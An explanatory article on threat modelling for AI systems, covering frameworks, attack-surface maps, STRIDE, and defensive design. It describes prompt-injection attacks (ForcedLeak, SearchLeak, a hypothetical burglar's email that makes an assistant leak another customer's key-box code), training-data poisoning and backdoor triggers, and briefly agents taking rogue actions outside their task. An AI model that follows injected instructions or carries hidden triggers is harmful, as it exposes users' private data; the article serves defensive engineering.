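# Threat modelling for AI systems: mapping the attack surface, and how frameworks for policymakers differ from those for engineers

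## What threat modelling is, and the parts of an AI system

Threat modelling is a structured way to describe a system, find what could go wrong with it, and decide what to do. Software engineers developed it to find weaknesses in a design while it is still easy to change, and people who build, study and regulate AI systems now use versions of it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes much of the standard vocabulary of computer security, defines it in its *threat modeling* glossary entry as a form of risk assessment that covers both attack and defence, for anything from a single piece of data to a whole computing environment. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, written by a group of practitioners, describes it in *What is threat modeling?* as analysing representations of a system to identify security and privacy concerns, which makes the quality of the analysis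 depend on the quality of the drawing or description used.

### The four questions

Adam Shostack (2024), in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, gives the form that much present practice follows. Shostack is a security consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, and he arrived at the wording between 2006 and 2014:

1. "What are we working on?" The team describes the system, often with a diagram.
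2. "What can go wrong?" The team lists the threats it can find.
3. "What are we going to do about it?" The team chooses a response to each threat.
4. "Did we do a good job?" The team checks its own work.

Many Microsoft employees did important work on the method from roughly 1999 to 2012, as part of the company's effort to secure its own products. The work began with a 1999 paper by Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg, "The threats to our products". Early versions of the method had more stages and more technical names. The four questions replaced those stages because a chief executive and an intern can both answer them.

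Shostack defends the wording of each question. "Working on" is narrower than "building" because it directs a team to the part it is changing now, where fixes are easy, and away from finished parts that nobody wants to reopen. As a result, two teams who each examine their own half of a product may both miss a threat that arises from the combination. Shostack accepts this because, he argues, the wider the view, the smaller the share of findings that anyone can act on. "What can go wrong?" avoids an argument over what counts as a threat. The third question allows for more than repair, since a team can reduce a risk, remove it, accept it or transfer it (by insurance, for instance). His example is a company that stops collecting pictures of identity documents at sign-up because it never uses them again and would have to protect them.

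The fourth question began as a mechanical check that a diagram and a list of threats existed. It now also covers whether the work was effective and efficient. The Threat Modeling Manifesto uses "a good enough job" rather than "a good job", which suits beginners, though Shostack objects that "good enough" is hard to assess. Some of his suggested tests rely on the participants' opinions, such as whether they would do it again. Others check whether later security tests and incident reports turn up fewer or milder problems, which takes longer but reveals more about what the team missed.

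### The basic vocabulary

An online shop can serve as an example for the terms that follow.

An **asset** is something valuable that needs protection. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* includes both tangible assets, such as card data, and intangible ones, such as customer trust. The shop's assets are its customers' card numbers and addresses, its money, and its reputation for delivering what people ordered.

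A **threat** is an event or circumstance that could do harm through the system. For example, one customer might read another's order by changing the order number in the web address. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* counts accidents as threats, as well as attacks. A malicious administrator, a careless one or a power failure could each take the same server offline. Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* warns that some security specialists use "threat" to mean the attacker rather than the event.

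A **vulnerability** is a weakness that an attacker could exploit or an accident could trigger. In the shop, the vulnerability is that the order page never checks whose order it is showing. NIST also counts weaknesses outside the software, in governance, business processes and dependence on suppliers.

**Risk** combines how bad the harm would be with how likely it is:

risk = f(impact, likelihood)

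NIST does not specify how to combine likelihood and impact, although many organisations multiply them. Likelihood covers both the chance that someone attempts the attack (or the accident starts) and the chance that harm follows. For example, if order numbers run in sequence, anyone can guess the next one, so the likelihood is high. The impact depends on whether the order page shows only a delivery date or also a home address.

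A system's **attack surface** is every point where someone could influence the system, or take something from it, against its owner's wishes. NIST's *attack surface* glossary entry places these points on the system's boundary. For the shop, they include the login form, the search box, the staff administration page and the feed suppliers use to update prices. No Starch Press' *AI Threats*, a chapter from a book on AI security, gives the example of a phone, where an attacker can get in through the charging port, the wireless network, a text message or any installed app, and each additional app adds to the surface.

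A **trust boundary** is a place where data or commands pass between parts that are trusted to different degrees. The shop has one between the customer's browser, which the customer controls, and the shop's server. The server usually needs to check who sent a request and whether its content is acceptable.

A **data flow diagram** shows these things on one page. According to O'Reilly's *Modeling Systems*, the form comes from the structured analysis of software in the 1970s, well before threat modelling, and no formal standard fixes its shapes. Its four kinds of element are external entities (people or systems outside), processes, data stores, and the flows between them. Threat modellers add trust boundaries, usually as dashed lines. Teaching material from Edinburgh Napier University adds two rules, that every flow must begin or end at a process and that every process needs at least one input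 and one output. The shop's simplest diagram has a customer, a web server and an order database. One arrow runs from the customer to the server and another from the server to the database. The first rule forbids an arrow directly from the customer to the database. Shostack says a team can also use a whiteboard sketch or a diagram of message sequences, as long as it answers the first question.

### The parts of an AI system

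Suppose the shop now adds an assistant that answers customers' emails, looks up orders and issues refunds. It uses a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to produce new text. Information passes through such a system in roughly this order.

*Training data* is the material from which the model learned. It usually comes from many sources, most of which the company deploying the model does not control. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, an early Microsoft guide, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) included the training data and the machines that store it in the threat model, and told engineers to assume that an attacker had already tampered with both the data and its supplier.

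*Weights* are the learned numbers that make up the trained model. They replace much of the logic that a programmer would otherwise write. An engineer can spot a missing check by reading the order page's code, but cannot read billions of weights in the same way.

*Instructions* are text the developer writes to describe the assistant's job, for example that it may give refunds up to a certain amount. The system gives the model these instructions together with the customer's message.

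*Retrieved documents* are texts the system fetches to help with a particular request, such as the returns policy or a web page about a product. Many systems keep them in a vector store, a database that finds passages by similarity of meaning.

*Tools* are functions that the model can call to read or change something outside itself. The order lookup and the refund function are both tools. An *agent* is a system that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools.

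*Memory* is text that the system saves from one session and places before the model in a later one.

*Output* may be a reply that a person reads, or a command that another program carries out.

*Users* write the requests and act on the answers. For that reason, Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* lists users' safety and their trust in the output among the assets, and recommends that teams consider people who rely on a wrong answer when no attacker is involved.

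Data can loop back to earlier parts of the system. The result of a tool call returns to the model as new text, memory carries text from one session into later ones, and some developers train later models on users' conversations. The step at which software combines instructions, documents, memory and the user's message into a single prompt should appear separately on the diagram, and Microsoft treats it as a security boundary. Microsoft also reports, without giving figures, that many teams see AI systems fail more often in the gaps between components than at their obvious boundaries. If that is right, Shostack's advice that each team should examine its own part is riskier for an AI system than for an ordinary shop.

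Analysts also disagree about where trust should begin. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a case study of a healthcare system, has eight trust zones:

- the user
- the healthcare platform
- external resources
- the orchestrator (the software that coordinates the other parts)
- the interaction with the language model
- external communication
- model management
- data logging

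The analysis treats every flow between zones as a possible path of attack and assumes that flows within a zone are secure. No Starch Press likewise puts the databases and the model behind the interface in a high-trust zone, where an analyst may reasonably assume that the data is accurate. Marshall and colleagues set the opposite rule for training data. Large zones keep the work manageable, but if a team puts the document store and the model in the same zone, a hostile document can reach the model through a flow that no one examined.

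### Hosted models and public weights

A hosted model runs on its provider's machines, and customers send requests and receive replies through an application programming interface (API). If a model's weights are public, anyone can download them and run a copy.

The shop's diagram depends on whether it uses a hosted model or downloads the weights. With a hosted model, the training data and weights stay in the provider's system, and the shop sees only the inputs and outputs. It must also trust the provider with its customers' messages. If the shop downloads the weights, the model becomes a file in its own data store. The shop then has to check where the file came from, protect it against alteration and secure the machines that run it. No Starch Press draws the same contrast with two diagrams, one showing only access through the API and the other showing the whole path from data collection through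 training to deployment, which has many more points to defend.

A developer that hosts its model keeps more control after release than one that publishes the weights. A host can identify its customers, keep records, limit requests, block an account and replace a faulty model for everyone at once. Marshall and colleagues ask whether a company can promptly revoke a customer's access, which applies only to a hosted service. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot recall the copies, and anyone who has one can train it further, including to remove its refusals. However, outsiders can examine a public model far more closely than one they reach only through an API.

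### Two properties that make AI hard to model

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the customer's email and the retrieved web page as one sequence of text, so a sentence in the email can work as an instruction. Specialists call text written for this purpose prompt injection. Ordinary software can separate instructions from data more firmly. When the shop's server searches its database for a customer's name, a careful programmer sends the command and the name separately, so that the database treats the name as data even if it contains commands. Developers of language models can mark untrusted passages and train models to give them less authority, which helps but doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore commands in them. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* describes this mixing of instructions and data as a blurring of data paths and control paths. On a data flow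 diagram, any arrow into the model may therefore carry a command, even if it is labelled as data.

The other property is that nobody can fully predict how a model will behave on new inputs. Many systems choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Even without this randomness, a small change in phrasing can change the result, and nobody can test every phrasing. Microsoft adds that models perform unevenly across languages, dialects and cultures, so a test in one is weak evidence about another. The analyst therefore has to consider a range of behaviour, including rare and severe failures.

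Microsoft therefore concludes that multiplying impact by likelihood does not work for very large systems. A failure that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a service with billions of daily interactions, yet its "low likelihood" lowers its priority. Microsoft would set priority by impact alone and use likelihood to choose the response, with human review for rare and severe failures and automatic controls for frequent ones. The warning is sound, but the multiplication is less at fault than Microsoft suggests, because the mistake is to measure likelihood per interaction. NIST already assesses likelihood over a stated period, such as six months or a year, and allows for the expected frequency of an event that is almost certain to happen. Over a year, the one-in-a-million failure is almost certain in a service of this size.

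### Two meanings of "threat model"

To an engineer, a threat model is the result of analysing a particular system. The shop's threat model would contain a diagram of its system, the threats the team found and the decision on each. In writing on AI policy, the term often means a description of how someone could cause harm in society. For example, a person with little training might use a model's advice to release a dangerous pathogen. Such a description need not mention any particular product. The person may be an ordinary paying customer, and the victims may never have used the system.

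NIST uses a separate term, "threat scenario", that comes close to the policy meaning. It defines a threat scenario as a set of events with a source, ordered in time, that ends in harm. Scenarios are useful to engineers too, because an attacker can reach some weaknesses only after exploiting others, and a list that treats each weakness separately will not show this. NIST also values them because a scenario "tells a story", which makes it useful for explaining a risk to other people. The two meanings overlap because an engineer's threat model can contain scenarios, but a policy scenario does not specify which component of which system someone should change.

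NIST groups analyses by whether they start from vulnerabilities, threats, or assets and impacts, and work on AI divides in roughly the same way. Analysts who start from the system draw its parts and flows and ask what could go wrong at each. Those who start from the attacker ask what a person or group with given methods and resources could do to the system. Those who start from the harm choose an outcome to prevent and trace the paths that could lead to it.

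## Starting from the system: the attack surface in data, models, tools and users

Software teams usually begin a threat model with the system because they know, or can find out, which parts it has and how data moves between them. They know far less about who might attack it. Shostack says he asks "What are we working on?" first because a team should be able to answer it, whereas attackers and assumptions are harder to list. *A Guide to Threat Modelling for Developers* (2020) gives similar advice, because developers can be certain about the structure and data flow of what they are building, while hacker groups, disillusioned employees and new worms are hard to predict.

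Starting from the system's parts also leads to fixes, because each part has an owner who can change it. If a team finds that the shop's order page never checks whose order it is showing, the page's owner can add that check, but the shop has no such control over a criminal gang. Shostack estimated in 2017 that 80–90% of the issues organisations find through threat modelling are reasonably straightforward to fix, with a known remedy such as a permission check or encryption. This is one consultant's estimate for ordinary software, and it covers only the problems teams found, which may be easier to fix than the ones they missed.

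Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), of the chip maker Intel, argue in *Threat Modeling for AI* that a description of the system's parts also stays useful as attacks change. Defenders who start from a published attack have to trace it through the product step by step, then repeat the work for the next one. If they instead record what each weakness would let an intruder read or change, they can reuse that record when a new attack appears.

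They start slightly differently, with assets, and count eight types in an AI system: inputs, outputs, explanations of outputs, datasets, model parameters, validation criteria, validation results, and hyperparameters (settings such as the model's architecture and learning rate). Shostack has long argued against this order. On the Shostack + Friends Blog (2014), he used the example of a bank, where everyone agrees that the asset is money, to argue that assets may help a team rank threats but need not be where it starts. For an AI system the disagreement matters less than it seems, because most of the eight types are also boxes or arrows on the diagram. Validation results are an exception, since few teams would draw the report that lists a model's known failures, even though an attacker could use it as a guide.

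The argument is weakest where defenders do not control the parts, as with a hosted model. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues name the lack of visibility into other companies' systems as one of the main difficulties of threat modelling for AI. The team can only record in the threat model what it assumes about such a part ("the provider does not train on our messages") and why, so that someone can at least challenge the assumption.

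### Maps of whole AI systems

For years, research on attacking AI dealt only with the model. *The AI Attack Surface Map v1.0* (Miessler, 2023) aims to cover everything around it too. Miessler published the map in May 2023, about two months after GPT-4 came out, when developers were only starting to connect language models to other software. Its five kinds of component are assistants, agents, tools, models and storage. Miessler defines assistants as systems that know a great deal about one person and can act as that person, for instance by sending money or posting on social media. Storage includes vector stores, which outside companies often host and attackers can break into by traditional means.

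Miessler took much of his vocabulary from LangChain, a software library for connecting models to tools. LangChain also lists prompts as a component, but Miessler treats them instead as the path an attack takes. Hostile text can enter at an agent, pass through a tool and take effect in whatever system the tool reaches. He compares this to an old attack on websites in which text typed into one page does its damage later, on a page the attacker never sees. A team that tests only the chat window would miss much of the attack surface.

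His map has gaps, and he called the first version quite incomplete. It lists attacks for agents, tools, storage and models but none for assistants, and it omits users as a component. It also treats the prompt only as a path, which hides the step where software assembles the prompt. Microsoft regards that step as a security boundary.

Google's later map, part of its Secure AI Framework (SAIF), covers more of the system's life. *SAIF risk map components* divides AI development into data, infrastructure, model and application. Data has its own area because it does part of the work that code does in ordinary software, so tampering with the weights can be as damaging as tampering with a program. *SAIF Risk Map* lists 15 risks and shows where each one enters, where it comes to light and where a team can reduce it. These places can be in different areas. For example, poisoned data enters while a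 developer is collecting or storing text, and is best dealt with at the data stage, even though it may show up only as odd behaviour in the finished model.

For agents, Google's *Focus on Agents* follows a request through four stages:

1. *Application and perception* gathers the user's instructions along with other material, such as an open document or a sensor reading.
2. *The reasoning core*, one or more models, turns this into a plan, often in a loop that takes in new information at each round.
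3. *Orchestration* connects the plan to memory, tools, retrieved content and any auxiliary models.
4. *Response rendering* formats the result for the user's screen.

Miessler's map has no counterpart to rendering, which can leak private data. If a reply contains a link to an image, the user's software may fetch the image automatically, and the address it requests can carry private data to whoever runs the server. This risk is easy to overlook because rendering seems only to display the reply.

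Google also marks whether the developer of a model or the company using it can apply each control. This is useful, though the division is sometimes too neat. Google assigns "rogue actions", meaning harmful things an agent does by accident or under an attacker's influence, only to the company using the model. Yet it names prompt injection as one cause of such actions and recommends training the model to defend against it, which is the developer's job. Shostack found a similar weakness in the longer paper that accompanies the map, *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025). In *Google’s approach to AI Agents*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he recommends the paper as a template that a team can fill in with its own details, but he wants it to be clearer about which tasks fall to Google and which to its customers. Google has since given the map's data to an industry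 group, the Coalition for Secure AI, which will maintain it as a shared risk map (CoSAI, 2025).

### Data

An attacker can tamper with training data without access to the developer's computers. Much of the data comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. Contractors write some of the examples used in later stages of training, and some systems learn from users' conversations or ratings. An attacker who tampers with any of these sources hopes to change how the model behaves for everyone who later uses it.

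*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption in earlier experiments that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, even a small percentage is an enormous amount of text, and a common objection to the threat of poisoning was that large models dilute the poison. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (individual weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents taught the models a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. In this study, the behaviour was producing gibberish.

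The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. At the 0.1% rate of earlier work, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length. The team also gave an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, further training to refuse harmful requests, and added poisoned examples that taught it to comply when a trigger appeared. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data.

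The result shows that developers cannot rely on a large training set to dilute poisoned documents in models of up to 13 billion parameters. It does not establish that 250 documents would be enough to poison the much larger models that leading companies now sell, or to produce subtler behaviour than gibberish. In the experiment, the documents were also placed directly in the training set, whereas a real attacker would first have to get them collected and past the developer's filters.

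An attacker can poison a retrieved document without a training run. Anyone who can edit the company wiki, post a product review or send in a file may be able to write text that the system later retrieves, and the text takes effect the first time that happens. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), written for the security company NCC Group, describes how players of an online game invented a character called Glorbo and filled a forum with excitement about it, which led an automated news site to publish an article on Glorbo. The company can undo this kind of poisoning by deleting the document, if it can find it, whereas removing what a model has learned from its trained weights is much harder.

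### Models

An insider, or someone who breaks into the machines that store or run a model, may be able to copy its weights. The thief then has a model that was expensive to make, and can use it and study it for weaknesses without the provider's monitoring. A paying customer can partly copy a model without a break-in by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. According to nccdavid, the result is usually a less capable imitation, so Google overstates it by describing this as reverse-engineering the weights. Google suggests limiting how many requests a customer can make, which slows the copying but also restricts legitimate heavy users.

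Customers may also extract the model's training data. Models sometimes reproduce passages of it word for word, including names and addresses, and do so more often when they have been trained on the same data too many times. Other methods only establish whether a particular person's record was in the training data, but even that can be damaging if the data came from a clinic. nccdavid points out that organisations may guard training data less strictly than the original records. People can then use the model to get around the database's permissions.

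Hidden behaviours mainly concern companies that download weights or build on someone else's model. An attacker who poisoned the data, or altered the file before the company received it, can set off the behaviour with a trigger that only the attacker knows and that ordinary testing is unlikely to find. Souly and colleagues taught a model with 6.9 billion parameters to change from English to German after a trigger. It behaved normally without the trigger and with similar-looking phrases. They then trained the model on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps to see whether this would remove the backdoor. The backdoor's success rate started at almost 100% and fell slowly, at different speeds depending on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. With only three such comparisons, they could not say why. Still, a company should not count on its own fine-tuning (additional training for a particular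 job) to remove whatever came with the model.

A model file can also carry ordinary malware. Some common formats let a file run code as soon as a program loads it, so a malicious file can take over the machine before anyone uses the model. Formats that store only numbers avoid this risk.

Finally, anyone who can influence a model's input can try to make it err. The best-known cases involve images. In one, researchers put small stickers on a stop sign and caused a vehicle's vision system to read it as a speed limit sign. The attacker gains one wrong decision at a chosen moment, which is far more serious on a road than in a photo album. Instead of causing errors, attackers can also use inputs that make the model do far more computation than the request warrants.

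### Tools

Tools widen the attack surface more than any other part of the system, because they turn the model's text into actions. Three weaknesses recur: the agent reads content written by outsiders, has more permissions than its task requires, or uses a tool from a careless or hostile third party.

ForcedLeak, a flaw in the software company Salesforce's Agentforce platform for building agents, combined outside content with broad access. Noma Security discovered it and reported it to Salesforce on 28 July 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025). It scored 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard severity scale. Many companies using Salesforce have a public web form where visitors can leave their details for the sales team. Noma's researchers put hidden instructions in the form's description field. These had no effect until an employee asked the agent an ordinary question about the new enquiry. The agent then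 followed both the employee's request and the hidden instructions. According to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, the agent searched the customer database for sensitive information and generated an image request that sent the results to an outside server.

The stranger never logged in or spoke to the agent. A map of only the chat interface would have left out the web form. Marking the customer database as internal, and therefore safe, would also have been a mistake, because strangers write to it every day.

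Salesforce fixed the flaw by restricting the agent to trusted web addresses and regaining control of an expired domain that attackers could have used, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. The fix blocks the way out for data, but injection is still possible. Willison, a programmer who writes about the security of language models, thinks the way out is the right place to act. He uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. He argues that a filter that stops 99% of injections is not good enough, because an attacker will keep trying until one gets through, so the defender should remove one of the three completely. The way out is usually the easiest to remove, but an assistant whose job is to send email needs it, so the company may have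 to cut the assistant's access to private data instead.

The damage an injection can do depends on the agent's permissions. Miessler imagines an agent connected to twelve tools, only three of them meant for the public, and a cleverly worded message that gets it to use the other nine. If the agent's account had access only to the three public tools, no message could get it to use the rest.

A third-party tool's description can be dangerous, as well as its code. A model chooses tools by reading short descriptions of what each one does, which are included in its prompt. Anyone who can edit a description can therefore add to the model's input, even when the tool is never called. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues classify this as the ability to "contribute" to an asset without being able to read or replace it. They also trace how one form of access leads to another, usually weaker one. For example,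 full control of the training data gives influence over the model, and full control of an input gives influence over the output.

When a model can use tools, someone with only loose influence over its wording might still get it to issue a correctly formed command, which a database will carry out in full. This may be why security staff have classified such problems under existing categories. MITRE's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) is the official record of a flaw in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, that let outsiders view sensitive information. It classes the flaw as command injection, a category for programs that fail to neutralise special characters in their input. Neutralising special characters is not a remedy when the input is a prompt, because an ordinary English sentence contains none.

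### Users

Users appear on this map in two roles, as people who can attack and as people whom others can attack through the system.

A customer can misuse an assistant with no technical access beyond the message box. The security company Tenable built a demonstration agent in Copilot Studio and used a simple prompt injection to make it disclose several customers' records, including credit card information. The same approach could get someone a free holiday. Tenable sells security products and chose the set-up itself, so the demonstration is weak evidence of how often real agents would fail, but it does show what a dishonest customer could gain. Other misuse harms people outside the system, as when a user asks for help with a fraud. Engineers can easily leave such cases out of a threat model because the system's owner may lose nothing.

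An attacker can also work through an honest user. In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that could give an attacker access to the victim's inbox and stored files after one click. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* reports that the attack combined three flaws: a prompt injection, a timing fault in how the page displayed its content, and a weakness that made Microsoft's search engine forward a request. Microsoft rated the vulnerability 10, the maximum severity, and has patched it. Only one of the three flaws was specific to AI. AI specialists reviewing the model and web specialists reviewing the page might each have found a fault and rated it as minor.

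Over-reliance on a model can cause harm without an attacker. nccdavid describes a factory that relies on a model to stop its machines when conditions threaten life. If the model fails to act, people may die, so the factory should also have a simple automatic check for conditions already known to be dangerous. Users can also trust an agent too much when they make a request. Díaz and colleagues describe someone who tells an agent to email "Mike" about a project, and the agent picks the wrong Mike. Agents can also act outside their task even when there is no attacker and the request is clear.

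Over-reliance also weakens the most common safeguard for tools, which is to ask the user to approve each important action. Google recommends asking for approval whenever an agent changes a user's data or acts on the user's behalf. But an employee who has approved several hundred correct actions may stop reading the requests and approve one that an attacker caused. Users would probably pay more attention to each request if the system asked less often, and only about irreversible actions.

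Insiders already have access that outsiders must steal. A developer can change the assistant's instructions, a clerk can plant text in a record, and a departing employee can ask an assistant to collect in minutes documents that would have taken days to find. Where several people share an agent, it may also confuse one person's authority with another's. Díaz and colleagues therefore suggest asking how the agent identifies who is giving an instruction and whether it keeps a separate memory for each person.

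### How to draw the map

*A Guide to Threat Modelling for Developers* recommends a first session of about 90 minutes on a small piece of the system, drawn on a whiteboard with technical and non-technical staff present. For an agent, the small piece should be one whole path, from the incoming text to the last tool, because half of a path can look harmless. Five steps produce the map:

1. *List the parts and their owners.* Include parts that belong to someone else, such as a hosted model, and write down what the team assumes about them.
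2. *Draw the flows.* The guide advises drawing each arrow from the place where the request begins. Results that return to the model need their own arrows.
3. *Mark who can write to each input.* The answer should name people ("anyone with our address"), since a label such as "internal" says where data sits and not who wrote it.
4. *Mark what each output can trigger.* Note which actions no one can undo and which happen when nobody is watching.
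5. *Trace every path from an untrusted input to a consequential action.* Assume that the model will follow any instruction it reads, and see what would still stop the action.

The assumption in the last step is deliberately pessimistic. A well-trained model will refuse many hostile instructions, but the team cannot know which ones, so a path that is safe only when the model refuses belongs on the list.

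### An invented example: the email assistant

A hypothetical company that services home boilers has an assistant, built on a hosted model, that reads customers' emails, looks up and updates their records, and sends replies. The records contain addresses, appointment times and, for customers who are out during the day, the code to the box where they leave a key. The attack path below resembles the one in ForcedLeak.

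The first four steps might give this table:

| Part | Owner | Who can write to it or steer it | What it can trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming email | IT department | Anyone in the world | A run of the assistant |
| Instructions | The company's developers | The developers | The assistant's general behaviour |
| Hosted model | The provider | The provider, and people whose text was in the training data | A call to any tool |
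| Customer records | Customer service | Staff, the assistant, and customers through a web form | New text for the model to read |
| Lookup tool | The developers | The model chooses the customer | Disclosure of any record to the model |
| Edit tool | The developers | The model chooses the record and the change | A change to any record |
| Send tool | The developers | The model chooses the recipient and the text | Mail to any address, with no way to recall it |

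A burglar wants to know when a certain house will be empty and how to get in. The burglar emails the company what looks like a question about prices. Further down the email, the burglar adds an instruction for the assistant to include another customer's details in its answer. The program adds the email to the prompt, and the model treats the burglar's instruction as part of its task and requests the other customer's record.

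The lookup tool checks that the request comes from the assistant, which it does. Because the assistant serves every customer, its account can read every record. The tool returns the address, the appointment and the key box code, which are added to the prompt. The model writes a reply that includes them, and the send tool delivers it to the burglar. Each tool has worked as its developers intended, and no one has guessed a password or broken into a server.

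The table contains other paths. The burglar could ask the assistant to replace the victim's email address with a new one. The company's ordinary appointment reminders would then go to the burglar, even if the assistant were allowed to email only addresses on record. Or a customer could leave hostile text in the notes field of the web form, where it would stay until someone else's question led the assistant to read that record. Díaz and colleagues warn of the same persistence in agents with memory, which can store an instruction as if it were a fact and act on it in an unrelated task.

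The company could defend several points on this path. It could screen incoming mail for suspicious instructions, and Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* asks whether an agent does this and whether its owners have tested it with prompt injection. Screening will catch crude attempts, but for Willison's reason it should not be the only barrier. Having a member of staff approve each reply would stop the burglar if that person noticed that the details belonged to someone else, but it would take up much of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

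nccdavid proposes separating the work between two models, so that a model without tools reads the untrusted text and the model with tools never sees it. That suits an assistant that summarises product reviews. It fits an email assistant less well, because the stranger's message is also the request that the assistant has to act on. The company could use a limited version in which the reading model passes on only a choice from a fixed list, such as "wants to move an appointment".

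The most reliable fix is to restrict the lookup tool to the record of the customer who is writing. The ordinary program around the model could identify that customer and set the restriction before the model sees the email. The model could then follow the burglar's instruction and still find nothing. This applies nccdavid's general rule that normal access controls, rather than the model, should protect users' records. A sender's address is easy to forge, so the program would need a better check, such as a login or a code sent to the customer's phone. The edit tool needs the same restriction, with a separate confirmation for any change of contact details. Some legitimate requests would then fail, such as one from a landlord about a tenant's boiler, and staff would have to handle those.

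Google has built a similar working example. Help Net Security's *Google's $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* describes an open-source agent for customer support and returns whose designers assumed that someone could manipulate it. Safeguards outside the model check the agent's actions and block dangerous ones.

The results of the trace depend on what the team already knows. A team that had never heard of prompt injection would see the arrow from the mailbox to the model as a delivery of data and move on. Checklists such as STRIDE, which apply the same questions to every part and flow, exist partly to make up for such gaps in knowledge.

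## From the map to a list of threats: STRIDE and its versions for AI

Microsoft's developers once brainstormed to turn a diagram into a list of threats. According to Microsoft's *STRIDE chart* (2007), they did much better with some structure. In *Uncover Security Design Flaws Using the STRIDE Approach*, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues (2006) write that brainstorming is limited by what people know and what they happen to remember that day.

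### How STRIDE works

STRIDE is a checklist of six threat types that Kohnfelder and Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999. Each type violates a property that a secure system should have, and each applies to only some elements of a data flow diagram.

| Threat type | Meaning | Property it violates | Elements to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | Authentication | Processes, external entities |
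| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | Integrity | Processes, data stores, data flows |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when no evidence can settle the matter | Non-repudiation | Processes, external entities |
| Information disclosure | Seeing data without permission | Confidentiality | Processes, data stores, data flows |
| Denial of service | Making something unavailable, often by overloading it | Availability | Processes, data stores, data flows |
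| Elevation of privilege | Doing something one has no permission to do | Authorisation | Processes |

A process is exposed to all six threats because it runs code, holds data and acts under an identity. An external entity is outside the team's control, so the team asks only whether someone could impersonate it and whether it could later deny what it did. A version of the table taught at Rose-Hulman, an American engineering college, marks repudiation with a question mark for data stores. Repudiation clearly applies to logs, since anyone who can alter a log can destroy the evidence.

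The team takes one element at a time and asks a question for each STRIDE letter that applies. In Microsoft's example, data passes from a web server to a browser, and the team asks whether it matters if an attacker can read the data. If it does, the team chooses a remedy that protects confidentiality, such as encryption. Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, says the company designed its process for engineers with only a little security expertise.

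STRIDE's six categories are too general to bring every attack to mind. Hernan and colleagues work through a system that collects sales figures from staff laptops, where "tampering" at first suggests someone altering the figures in transit. Microsoft also had threat trees, which break each threat to each kind of element into more specific questions. One question is whether an attacker could record a valid message and send it again. A salesperson competing for a trip to Hawaii could do this to submit the same sales twice, which the analysis had not covered until then. Microsoft could add new attacks to the trees as they appeared. Much of the work on adapting STRIDE to AI adds this kind of detail to the six categories.

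### STRIDE and the email assistant

Applied to five parts of the boiler company's email assistant, the checklist might produce this list:

| Part | Element | Threats the team might list |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | External entity | Someone writes from a forged customer address (S). A customer denies having asked for a change (R). |
| Email on its way to the prompt | Data flow | Someone alters it (T), reads it (I) or sends so many that real ones have to wait (D). |
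| Customer records | Data store | Someone changes a record (T), copies the key box codes (I) or takes the database offline (D). |
| Lookup tool | Process | Another program poses as the assistant (S). Someone changes the tool's code (T). No log shows which email led to a lookup (R). An error message reveals a customer's details (I). Repeated lookups slow the tool down (D). A caller gets records it has no right to see (E). |
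| Hosted model | Process | An impostor's server receives the prompts (S). Someone alters the model's instructions (T). Nobody can show why it called a tool (R). One customer's details appear in a reply to another (I). Very long emails use up the budget (D). A customer gets it to do what only staff may do (E). |

A team can easily find forged addresses, missing logs and overloaded services with the checklist. The check for missing logs is a useful addition because a team that traces paths from input to action may not ask what evidence an attack would leave.

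Prompt injection fits STRIDE's categories badly. The burglar's email reaches the prompt unaltered, so there is no tampering, and it can come from a genuine address, so the attack doesn't need spoofing. Information disclosure describes the damage but not how it came about. Elevation of privilege is closest, because the burglar can use the assistant's access to every record. Yet a team that asks about elevation of privilege at the lookup tool may correctly answer that only the assistant can call the tool and that it has permission to do so, and then move on without noticing the attack.

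Hernan and colleagues tell teams not to worry much about labels. Deleting a salesperson from a list could count as tampering or as denial of service, and either label is fine as long as the team records the threat. But the label also suggests a remedy. If the team files prompt injection under tampering, it may add digital signatures, which would show only that the burglar's email wasn't altered in transit. Filing it under elevation of privilege suggests authorisation instead, and so limits on which records the lookup tool can fetch.

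Some harms don't fit any STRIDE category, because STRIDE covers security. For example, the assistant might tell a customer that a leaking boiler is safe to use, even though nobody has impersonated anyone or broken into anything. A team has to look for such errors separately.

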